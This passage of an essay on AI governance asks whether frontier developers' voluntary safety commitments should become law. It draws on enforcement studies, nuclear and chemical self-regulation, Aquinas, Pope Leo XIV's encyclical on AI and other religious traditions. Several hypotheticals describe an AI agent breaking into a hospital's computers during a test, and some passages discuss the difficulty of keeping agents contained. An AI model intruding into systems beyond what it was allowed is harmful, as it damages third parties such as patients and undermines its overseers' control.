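To put the objection about foreign competitors in terms of the game, suppose A operates under the law and B operates in a country without one. A keeps its safeguard because of the expected penalty of 3, while B drops its own and faces no penalty. A gets 4 and B gets 10, whereas without the law both would have dropped their safeguards and got 5. The law leaves A 1 worse off and B 5 better off, and the public has one careful developer instead of none. That helps a good deal if each developer can cause accidents independently, but much less if the main danger comes from whichever developer is ahead.

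Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by regulating sales in their territory wherever the seller is based, as the EU does for AI models on its market. This doesn't cover a model that a foreign developer uses only at home. An international agreement could, but governments have mostly made declarations so far. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind AI. Such commitments are the same kind of promise that companies make to the public, and The National called for governments to turn them into coherent rules.

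The objection also applies to voluntary restraint, since keeping an expensive promise puts a developer at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. It is therefore an argument against acting alone, with or without a law. It is strongest for the most expensive safeguards and weaker for duties such as reporting a break-in within a few days, which would have little effect on who leads the industry.

### Whether penalties weaken moral motives

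People who keep a rule because it is right may care less about it once there is a penalty for breaking it. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of parents who were late to collect their children from day care in Haifa, Israel.

The study covered ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres abolished the fine without giving a reason. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

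| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The two groups had not differed significantly at the start.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. Their contract with the centre did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. On that account, they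 still saw it as a service, now free, after the fine was removed.

The fine that Gneezy and Rustichini studied, for collecting children late from day care, was small compared with the fines of 75 shekels for illegal parking and 1,000 for driving through a red light, and with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged. They did not claim that every fine would increase lateness, as this one did, and they expected a large enough fine to reduce it. A later attempt to reproduce the result, using survey questions about imagined situations, found that fines reduced lateness and that people returned to their earlier behaviour once the fines ended. Survey answers may differ from what parents would actually do, but ten day-care centres are also a narrow basis for a general theory of punishment.

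The explanation based on kindness probably applies only partly to companies. Company lawyers already ask what a breach would cost, so the leaders of a large firm may have less goodwill for a fine to displace. A fine may affect employees more. An engineer who wants to delay a dangerous release could find it harder to persuade her managers once they can compare the delay with a modest fine. The Haifa experiment provides no direct evidence about this.

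The explanation based on information applies more easily to AI developers. A developer without a statute cannot be sure how a government would respond to a serious breach, and the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the response can be drastic. A law with a low maximum fine could replace that uncertainty with a penalty the developer can afford. So the experiment is a better argument against small fines than against binding law. It also gives legislators a reason to be careful with trial periods, because companies may not return to their former restraint after a repeal. Drafters can reduce both risks by giving officials stronger remedies than a fine and by making it clear that paying a fine does not make a violation permissible.

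### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Chemical companies and nuclear operators both set up self-regulation programmes after disasters. The nuclear programme operated alongside a public authority that inspected the same plants and could close them, while no outside body enforced the chemical industry's code.

The US chemical industry's association created Responsible Care in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and public opinion of the whole industry had fallen. All members of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by the time of King and Lenox's study, published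 in 2000, it had never expelled anyone for this.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. In one type of analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so members did improve, but apparently not because of the programme.

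Adverse selection and moral hazard would explain these results. In adverse selection, poor performers join a scheme to hide among better ones, while in moral hazard, members join and then avoid the effort because nobody can check or punish them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) had already identified weaknesses of this kind in Responsible Care and argued for a more effective form of regulation.

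It is hard to know how the members would have behaved outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. With data up to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution that they could attribute to Responsible Care. The programme's record on accidents may be better, since other research on the same period found that participation made accidents less likely.

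From 2005 the association required third-party certification, but this alone did not fix the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. The White House Accord may have the same weakness, since it also relies on outside auditors and has no penalties.

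US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It had no legal power over them. Its teams evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum, and it used pressure from other operators to get plants to improve. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed plants, inspected them itself and imposed penalties. King and Lenox report two cases in which INPO revealed its assessment to the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

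INPO's work sometimes left the public with less safety information. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. INPO argued that operators would be less candid if its reports were public, but GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices anyway.

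The NRC still thinks highly of the institute. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO's influence may not come only from the legal authority behind it. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, credits insurance. US law in effect makes nuclear operators insure one another, and a plant outside INPO could hardly get cover. If he is right, INPO still depends on a sanction, but insurers impose it, either with the regulator or instead of it.

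Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation that one accident could ruin. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, as King and Lenox note, whereas AI developers compete fiercely. No authority licenses AI developers, and they have no comparable system of shared insurance. Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC now plans to reduce its inspections, partly because of the industry's good safety culture. If INPO needs a strong regulator behind it, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

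The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chair Bill Reilly said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The chemical and nuclear records support his view, although they are only two cases and differ in many other ways.

### Persuasion first, with sanctions behind it

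Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a general version of this arrangement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with officials using advice and persuasion at the base, where most cases end. If a company doesn't cooperate, officials move up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They move back down when the company starts to comply.

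The reasoning is that companies have mixed motives. Officials who begin with punishment antagonise the people inside a company who wanted to do the right thing, and officials who never punish invite cynical companies to exploit them. Persuasion works better when everyone knows that punishment can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have access to the regulator's information, partly to guard against capture by industry.

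Suppose an agency learns that a developer skipped a test required by its own safety framework. An official could first ask why and agree on a date for the test. If the developer missed that date, the agency could issue a formal warning, then an order with a penalty, and if necessary stop the model's use. Enforcement would begin with the developer's voluntary commitment. This also reduces the problem that the Haifa fine may have created, because the developer never has reason to think that a small payment is the worst that can happen.

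Escalation takes time, though, and a regulator needs repeated dealings with a company to judge its good faith. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Society can learn from a local disaster like this, but perhaps not from a global AI failure. Where one breach could do irreparable harm, officials need the power to start near the top of the pyramid.

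### Broad principles and detailed rules

A legislature can set a broad principle, such as requiring frontier models to be "safe and secure", or a detailed rule, such as requiring developers to test them for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares the two approaches. Detailed rules give companies more certainty than broad principles and are easier to enforce, but they can encourage box-ticking, and they go out of date sooner as technology changes. Most laws fall between the two, and a single law can be specific about one duty and general about another.

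Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They say rules should become more detailed as knowledge improves. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Someone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

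Close oversight is the most important part of this advice for a legislature to include. If nobody outside the company can judge whether a model is "safe and secure", the developer decides what the words mean, as it does with a voluntary commitment. Even careful outsiders struggle with broad language, as the scorers of the 2023 commitments found, so it makes sense to write detailed rules wherever the subject allows. A legislature can already set a deadline for reporting a break-in, because a number of days is unambiguous, but a duty to keep agents under control has to stay general until there are reliable tests for it.

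### A test for a single commitment

The case for legal force differs from one promise to the next, even within the same document. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Would a breach seriously harm people who have no say in the company's decisions?
2. Will the company or its successors have a strong reason to break the promise when it matters most?
3. Can the promise be worded so that an outsider could tell whether the company had kept it?
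4. Could a public body detect a breach and respond in a way that outweighs what the company gained?
5. Would the law still do more good than harm if rivals abroad ignored it or the technology changed?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the commitment can usually stay voluntary. If both answers are yes but the answer to the third or fourth is no, the wording or the agency needs improving before a law will achieve much. The fifth question is a judgement about costs, and people who agree on everything else may answer it differently.

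The 2023 promise to use AI on society's greatest challenges fails the first question, because a company endangers no one by not using its models to address climate change. The accord's promise to hire an independent auditor passes the first two, because a poor audit could leave outsiders exposed and a strict one could delay a profitable release. It falls short on the third until someone defines "independent". Anthropic's former pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards is the hardest of the three to judge. It clearly passes the first two questions, but "adequate" is difficult to define, an agency would need considerable expertise to enforce the pledge, and an unregulated rival abroad would gain more from a pause than from any other safeguard.

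## Stating the purpose of the law: Catholic teaching on the common good

Judging whether a safeguard is "adequate" requires knowing whom it should protect and from what. A statute that protects investors in AI companies would impose different duties from one that protects patients in a hospital whose computers an AI agent might enter. Legislators often state a law's purpose in an opening clause, which judges and regulators can use when the rest of the wording does not settle a case. Catholic thinkers have asked what law is for since the Middle Ages, and recent popes have applied their answers to AI.

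### Aquinas on what makes a rule a law

The 13th-century Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas defined law in his *Summa Theologiae* as "an ordinance of reason for the common good", made by whoever has care of the community and promulgated, or announced to the people it binds. He defended each of these four parts in a separate article, and all four articles are online in English in New Advent's *Question 90. The essence of law*.

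Aquinas argued that law belongs to reason because law directs actions to an end, and only reason can do that. In his view, a sovereign's will has the force of law only when it accords with reason. Baur, in *Law and Natural Law*, explains that for Aquinas the will gives a command its power to move people, but that power has no aim without reason. A heavy fine would therefore not improve a law that imposes a pointless duty.

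Aquinas held that the purpose of law is the common good. He reasoned that people act in order to be happy and that each person is part of a community, so law must serve the happiness of the whole community. He cited Isidore of Seville, who held that laws should benefit all citizens and not serve anyone's private gain. A law can still single out particular actions, or as few as five companies, if it does so for the common good. An expensive requirement that kept small rivals out of the market without making anybody safer would fail this test.

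Only the whole people, or a public person who acts for them, can make a law. A private person can advise others to act well but cannot compel them. The head of a household can give orders, but these are not properly laws. A developer's safety framework resembles those household orders because staff may have to follow it, but the company cannot impose it on rivals. The White House Accord is closer to advice, since its text gives nobody the power to compel a signatory that ignores it.

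Promulgation matters because a rule cannot guide people who have no way of knowing it. If an official gave a developer a confidential instruction without the authority of a published statute, the instruction would not meet Aquinas's definition of law. The same instruction under a published statute could be lawful, because he treated a command about a particular case as the application of a law. Even people who are happy with how officials have used their powers over frontier developers so far therefore have a reason to put those powers into published statute.

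### Which wrongs the law should leave alone

In *Whether it belongs to the human law to repress all vices?* (online at CCEL), Aquinas argued that the law should forbid only the graver vices, which most people can avoid. These are chiefly the ones that hurt others and would make social life impossible if the law allowed them, such as murder and theft. He reasoned that a law must suit the people who live under it, most of whom are not perfect in virtue.

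He also feared that people who could not bear the demands of too strict a law would come to despise it and do worse things than before, so he thought the law should lead them to virtue gradually. A law requiring frontier models never to produce a harmful answer would probably have this effect, because every developer would be in breach from the first day and developers' lawyers would learn to treat breaches as normal.

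Aquinas's limit on the law, which protects people from duties they cannot perform, does not rule out a duty to control the strongest agents. A developer might object that nobody can yet control them reliably, but a company that cannot make an agent safe can still decline to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

In *Of Human Law*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas also considered the objection that it is better to make people good by admonition, which they follow willingly, than by law, which works against their will. He replied that advice is enough for people already inclined to virtue, but others need force and fear to stop them harming their neighbours, and may in time come to do willingly what they first did from fear. A small fine had the opposite effect on the day-care parents in Haifa. Aquinas offered no evidence that compulsion leads to willing obedience, but his main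 reason for compulsion was that it protects the neighbours, which it does even if the person restrained never becomes willing.

### Four principles in Magnifica Humanitas

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church and often for others. Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial society that gave Catholic social doctrine its modern form. Before turning to AI, he restated the doctrine's principles, four of which (paragraphs 59 to 76) bear most directly on the purpose of a law.

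Leo calls the common good "the social expression of the dignity recognized in every person". He starts from the definition given by the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, which describes it as the social conditions for human fulfilment. He adds that the overlap between particular interests does not amount to the common good. In AI policy, a code that all the leading developers could accept would reflect the overlap between their interests, but it might still leave out protections for people who never deal with those developers. Leo gives the state the task of reconciling sectoral interests with justice, without abandoning the most vulnerable.

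Under the principle of the universal destination of goods, the earth's resources are for everyone, and private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose. Leo extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data. He writes that it contradicts the principle for a few owners to keep these without "adequate forms of sharing and access". Legislators cannot infer from this whether developers should publish their model weights. Publication would let poorer countries run powerful models themselves, but nobody can take the weights back once criminals have copied them. Affordable access to a model that stays on its developer's computers might satisfy the principle at less risk.

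Leo explains that subsidiarity protects families, associations and local communities, and that people should make decisions at the level closest to those affected. He denies that this justifies the state's withdrawal, because smaller bodies often need public intervention before they can do their part.

Solidarity means recognizing that each person's future is tied to everyone else's and being firmly committed to acting on it. It can mean giving up an immediate benefit for the sake of others. Leo wants decisions about AI to take account of all peoples and of future generations. He told the International Catholic Legislators Network (*Address to Participants*, August 2026) that poorer nations risk becoming more dependent on richer ones. He also warns in the encyclical that subsidiarity without solidarity protects only particular interests. An example would be a state that used weak rules to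 attract developers while most of the people at risk lived elsewhere.

### Large companies as the highest level

In paragraph 71, Leo writes that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but the major economic and technological actors, which hold the expertise, the data and the power to decide. Subsidiarity therefore restrains these actors, so defenders of self-regulation cannot use it to argue that governments, as the higher bodies, should let companies police their own models. Leo says the companies may not impose their processes from above in an opaque and unilateral way, and that they owe independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data, and avenues for recourse.

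Paragraph 72 makes states and transnational institutions responsible for ensuring fair rules and effective safeguards, so that schools, universities, religious bodies and local associations have a voice. On this account, a government that regulates a frontier developer is protecting lower bodies from a higher one.

Calling a company a higher level than a state is questionable, because governments can fine a company, break it up or forbid it to sell its product. The US government used this kind of power with its export controls in June 2026. Leo's claim concerns practical power over daily life, and it fits best where people cannot easily avoid a company or find out what it is doing. Some of his examples, such as rules about who is visible online, suit social media platforms better than developers of frontier models. As employers, hospitals and schools come to depend on a few models, these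 examples apply increasingly to developers too. The principle still protects the freedom of lower bodies, including small AI companies, so the argument does not support a law that treats a start-up like a large company.

### From ethics to law in paragraphs 105 to 110

Leo's argument for law begins with responsibility, which he wants clearly defined at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions. To him, accountability means that people can identify who must answer for a decision, justify it and monitor it, and that they can challenge the decision and have any harm remedied. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital would need to find out who approved the test and who would pay for the damage.

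He writes in paragraph 106 that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract". Societies also need "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He expects that without these, the people who control data and computing power will shape the rules. He defends prudence and sometimes a slower pace in adopting AI, because institutions develop more slowly than the technology. Of the safeguards he lists, informed users help least when a failure harms someone who is not a user.

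In paragraph 107, on aligning AI with human values, Leo thinks that a more moral AI is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few". He wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and judge them by shared standards of social justice. This criticism applies to careful developers as well as careless ones, because a company could follow its own principles perfectly and still have chosen them without asking anyone. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded part of the point at the encyclical's presentation in May. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he said computer scientists cannot settle the ethical limits of AI alone, because incentives such as ambition and competition influence them too.

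If officials dictated a model's values, they too would be a few people deciding for everyone. In his August address to legislators, Leo said oversight should ensure that no single ideology or interest dictates those values. Drafters who accept this have more reason to require developers to publish and defend the principles they train into a model than to write those principles into a statute.

Leo returns to participation in paragraphs 108 and 109. He says communities should be able to make choices and corrections, and he objects to confining them to "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". An agency would not meet this requirement just by inviting comments on a standard it had already settled with five companies.

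Leo says in paragraph 5 that adequate regulatory tools are necessary, but in paragraph 110 he adds that "merely regulating it is insufficient" and that AI must be "disarmed". Disarming AI means freeing it from monopoly control and from a race for geopolitical or commercial dominance, and rejecting the idea that technical power confers a right to govern. Aquinas similarly denied private persons the right to make law because they do not have care of the whole community. A statute cannot remove the desire to win a race, but it can make cutting corners less profitable.

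### From the Rome Call to missing institutions

The Vatican's first major text on AI was a voluntary commitment. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The document encouraged new forms of regulation but could not impose any.

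In a message dated 8 December 2023, written for the Church's World Day of Peace the following January, Pope Francis urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He thought that states should also regulate AI at home, and that rules should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

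*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, deals mainly with how human intelligence differs from AI. It also places moral responsibility on the people who build and use AI systems, and says regulation should keep companies and other legal entities accountable for the consequences. The encyclical, issued in May 2026, explains more fully why the companies' power needs outside limits.

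On 30 October 2026 Leo received AI researchers at a meeting organised by the academy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* reports that the participants discussed how to turn ethical principles into concrete rules and institutional guarantees. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that developers were trying to build superhuman machines that could kill everyone.

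In a speech the Vatican published in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Pope Leo said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because this could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

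The Pope said that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the lack of effective international bodies to put them into practice is perhaps the most urgent problem. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

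The record of voluntary commitments partly supports his view. CSIS found much the same core duties in nine documents, so disagreement about general norms is not the main obstacle. But the scorers of the 2023 commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, which shows how much remains undecided after everyone has endorsed a principle. An institution would have to make those decisions as well as carry them out.

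Even after the later texts, the Vatican still asks companies for voluntary promises while asking governments for law. In May 2026, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, said that the current debate gave the Rome Call "very strong confirmation" (Rome Call, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

### Matching principles to legal mechanisms

In *Of Human Law*, Aquinas described two ways to derive a particular rule from a general principle. Some rules are conclusions, such as the rule that one should not kill, which follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others he called determinations, in which the lawmaker picks one of several acceptable forms, as a builder gives a house a particular shape. For example, we can reason that a wrongdoer deserves punishment, but the lawmaker has to choose the size of the fine. Most AI law consists of determinations, so the popes' texts can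 support a mechanism without requiring it. Paragraph numbers in the table refer to the encyclical.

| Principle | What the texts ask for | Possible legal mechanism | In the texts, or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law limited to grave harm | Forbid chiefly serious wrongs that hurt others (Aquinas) | A threshold of serious harm | Limit in the text; its use for AI inferred |
| Common good | Legal frameworks that reconcile private interests with justice (63, 106) | Duties to people who never dealt with the developer | Need for law in the texts; this duty inferred |
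| Accountability | An identifiable person who answers for decisions; remedies for harm (105) | Compensation rules; a named executive for each release | Remedies in the text; named executive inferred |
| Human responsibility | No legal personhood for AI systems (October address) | Lawsuits against the company and never the model | Opposition to personhood in the text; rule on lawsuits inferred |
| Subsidiarity as a restraint on large companies | Independent checks, transparency, recourse (71) | Independent audits, published safety frameworks, a complaints procedure | All three aims in the text; who audits, and when, inferred |
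| Subsidiarity as a voice for communities | A part in choices, not only in later oversight (72, 109) | Public consultation before an agency drafts a standard | Participation in the texts; procedure inferred |
| Universal destination of goods | Wider access; regulated ownership of data (67, 108) | Access for researchers and public bodies | Access in the texts; this form inferred |
| Solidarity | Attention to all peoples and future generations (76) | Risk assessments that cover people abroad | Inferred |
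| Political control of the pace | Politics able to slow things down (107) | Power to delay a release; licensing | Slowing down in the text; both powers inferred |
| Global common good | A binding treaty (Francis); effective international institutions (64, October address) | A treaty with an international inspectorate | Treaty in Francis's message; inspectorate inferred |

Leo wants politicians to be able to slow AI down, and someone who favours licensing can fairly say that it would give them that ability. But he has not endorsed licensing, and the texts support independent checks and remedies much more directly.

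### Whether the teaching is too general

Nearly everyone in the debate claims to serve the common good, and a legislator choosing between a disclosure law and a standards law will not find the answer in an encyclical. The signatories of the White House Accord could even say that their board committees and auditors provide independent oversight.

Leo does not claim to settle such choices. Omnes, a Catholic magazine, quotes his statement that social doctrine "does not claim to replace the responsibilities of politics and institutions". He also repeats Francis's view that on many specific questions the Church has no "definitive word" and should listen to scientific research and honest debate among scholars. Given Aquinas's distinction, this need not be an evasion, because if several laws would serve the purpose, people who know the technology and answer to voters should choose among them.

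The principles also rule out more than they first appear to. The accord gives outsiders no way to challenge a company's decision, provides no remedy for people the company harms, and lets each company choose its own auditor, so it falls well short of what Leo asks for even if every signatory keeps its word. A law that requires only disclosure does better on transparency but still fails. The objection still holds for the choice between strong options. Two legislators could accept every paragraph of the encyclical and disagree about whether a regulator should approve models before release, because they judge the size of the risk or the agency's competence differently.

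### Whether subsidiarity can support either side

Both sides of the dispute over state and federal law can appeal to subsidiarity. Supporters of state laws can quote Leo on making decisions close to the people affected. Supporters of a single national law can argue that one state cannot govern a model available everywhere, and that Leo expects higher authorities to intervene when necessary. He told legislators in August that oversight can be local, national and international, which is compatible with both positions.

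Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a task to a higher authority. They should show that the lower body cannot do it well, and the answer can differ from task to task. A town can decide whether its schools use a chatbot, but it cannot test a frontier model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. The principle also counts against a higher authority that forbids a lower one to act and then does nothing itself, because it neither supports the lower body nor does its work. In less clear cases, people have to argue from evidence about which body can do what, and they may well invoke subsidiarity to justify conclusions they had already reached.

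### Why non-believers should listen

Some of Leo's premises are religious. He derives solidarity from the belief that God created every person in his image, and the universal destination of goods from the belief that God gave the earth to all humanity. A citizen who does not share these beliefs may ask why they should influence a law that binds her. Leo also condemns abortion and euthanasia on the basis of the same human dignity (paragraph 55), so she may wonder whether accepting his reasoning about the law would commit her to other conclusions like these.

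Leo replies that reason can discover values that apply to everyone by examining human nature, and he addresses his letter to all people of goodwill. Many philosophers doubt that human nature yields such values, but people can accept his conclusions about AI without this argument. Whether they start from the belief that humans are made in God's image, a theory of rights or the experience of being ignored by a large company, they can agree that those who bear a serious risk should be able to question whoever creates it. How far religious reasons may support a law in a society of many faiths is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name of public reason.

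The Catholic Church's history of handling abuse internally and failing the victims also weakens its standing to lecture others. Leo acknowledges that social doctrine is also an examination of conscience for the Church, and he calls for transparency, regular assessment and reparation within it. Still, the Church's history strengthens the case against letting powerful institutions judge themselves.

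A drafter can put much of the teaching into a purpose clause without theology: "This Act protects people from serious harm caused by frontier AI models, whether or not they use those models, and ensures that they can examine and challenge a developer's decisions and obtain a remedy for harm." A believer and an atheist could both vote for this clause, for different reasons. The clause omits Leo's wider claims about sharing the benefits of AI and ending the race for dominance, which would need separate laws on competition, data and trade.

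## Other religious and moral traditions on norms and their enforcement

A believer and an atheist may agree on a law's purpose but disagree about how much of morality officials should enforce. Jewish, Islamic, Confucian and Protestant writers have all addressed that question, though mostly in relation to roofs, markets and rulers. The older texts don't mention AI, so anyone who applies them to a frontier developer is drawing their own inference.

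### Jewish law on foreseeable harm

Deuteronomy 22:8 tells anyone who builds a new house to put a parapet around the roof, so that they do not bring the guilt of bloodshed on the house if someone falls. People worked and slept on flat roofs, so falls were easy to foresee. The owner has to build the parapet before anyone gets hurt, and cannot excuse its absence by saying that guests should be careful.

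The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of early rabbinic debate, treated the parapet as one case of a wider duty. In Bava Kamma 15b, Rabbi Natan infers from the verse that nobody may keep a vicious dog or an unsafe ladder at home. The same passage lets a court put the owner under a ban, a form of social exclusion, until he removes the hazard. He therefore cannot pay to keep the dog, as the parents in Haifa could pay to be late.

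Maimonides, a 12th-century jurist and philosopher, wrote in his code, the *Mishneh Torah*, that the parapet must be at least ten handbreadths high, a little under a metre, and strong enough for someone to lean on. He exempted buildings where nobody lives, such as storehouses, and extended the duty to wells and pits. He also wanted courts to flog people who ignored the sages' safety rules and argued that risking their own lives was nobody else's business.

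A duty to contain an AI agent before testing it resembles the duty to build a parapet, since the developer creates the hazard and can foresee the harm. But engineers do not yet agree on what reliably contains a capable agent, so a legislator who borrows the principle has no standard comparable to the parapet's required height of ten handbreadths, which builders know is enough to stop a fall.

Jewish law also recognises conduct beyond the letter of the law (*lifnim mishurat hadin*). In a story in Bava Metzia (83a), porters break a barrel of wine belonging to Rabbah bar bar Hanan, and he takes their cloaks as compensation. The sage Rav tells him to return them. When the porters complain that they are poor and hungry after a day's work, Rav tells him to pay their wages too. Each time Rabbah asks whether this is the law, and Rav says it is, quoting Proverbs on walking in the way of good people.

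Later authorities disagreed about whether a court could force anyone to be this generous. Moses Isserles, in his 16th-century notes on the standard code of Jewish law, recorded the view that it could not, but noted that some disputed this. Aharon Lichtenstein, a rabbi and literary scholar, argued in a 1975 essay that Jewish law does demand such conduct, but the demand varies too much with the situation to work like an ordinary rule. On this view, a person can owe something that no statute spells out. A developer that complied with every regulation but refused to help a hospital its agent had harmed would be insisting on its strict legal rights, as Rabbah did at first.

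### Islamic law on public interest and inspection

When scripture did not settle a case, some medieval Muslim jurists appealed to *maslaha*, or public interest. Al-Ghazali (died 1111) defined it in *al-Mustasfa*, his treatise on legal theory, as protecting the five things that the law exists to preserve: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He worried that jurists would pass off their own preferences as the public interest. If no text supported a measure, he accepted it only when the need was vital and the benefit was certain and shared by the whole community. Two centuries later, al-Tufi let public interest prevail over specific texts on matters other than worship.

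Ghazali's worry applies to any statute that lets officials act "in the public interest" without defining the phrase. But few harms from a new technology are certain in advance, so a legislature that adopted his conditions as a general test would usually have to wait for the first disaster before acting. He meant the conditions for measures that have no support in scriptural texts, and many such texts support protecting life.

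*Hisba* is the duty to command right and forbid wrong, which jurists base on verses such as Quran 3:104. Ordinary Muslims could carry it out, but cities also had an official for it, the *muhtasib*, who mainly supervised markets. Al-Mawardi, an 11th-century judge in Baghdad, described the office in *The Ordinances of Government*. Unlike a volunteer, the muhtasib must object to wrongs, answer complaints and look for open wrongdoing even when nobody complains. He can appoint assistants, draw a salary from the treasury and impose limited punishments. He checks weights and measures, and he can stop a shipowner from overloading a vessel or sailing in dangerous winds.

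Passengers on an overloaded ship may not know they are in danger, which is a good reason to have an inspector, such as the muhtasib, who doesn't wait for a complaint. The same is true of people whose computers an AI agent might enter. The muhtasib's public salary also made him less dependent on the merchants than an auditor they choose and pay.

Al-Mawardi also barred the muhtasib from spying on what people keep hidden, unless a reliable person reports an irreversible wrong, such as a planned killing. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, Ghazali added an order of steps, which the historian Michael Cook analyses in *Commanding Right and Forbidding Wrong in Islamic Thought* (2000). A person who objects to a wrong should first explain, then admonish and speak harshly, and use force only after these fail. Ayres and Braithwaite arrived at much the same order for regulators nine centuries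 later.

Some modern governments have used hisba, the Islamic duty to command right and forbid wrong, to justify religious police who control dress and private conduct. Hisba therefore offers a model of inspection but does not settle which wrongs warrant it. Medieval market inspectors could also check the weight of a loaf themselves, which made their job easier than an AI regulator's would be.

### Confucius and the Legalists on punishment and shame

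In *Analects* 2.3, Confucius (551–479 BCE) contrasts two ways to govern. If a ruler leads people by regulations and keeps order by punishments, they will avoid the punishments but have no sense of shame. If he leads them by virtue and keeps order by ritual, they will have a sense of shame and correct themselves. Ritual (*li*) includes ceremonies as well as the manners and roles through which people learn what they owe one another.

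Someone who only fears punishment has no reason to behave well when nobody is watching, and in a laboratory nobody is watching most of the time. But Confucius did not want to abolish punishments. In *Analects* 13.3 he worries that if ritual decays, punishments will be misapplied, and people will then not know how to act.

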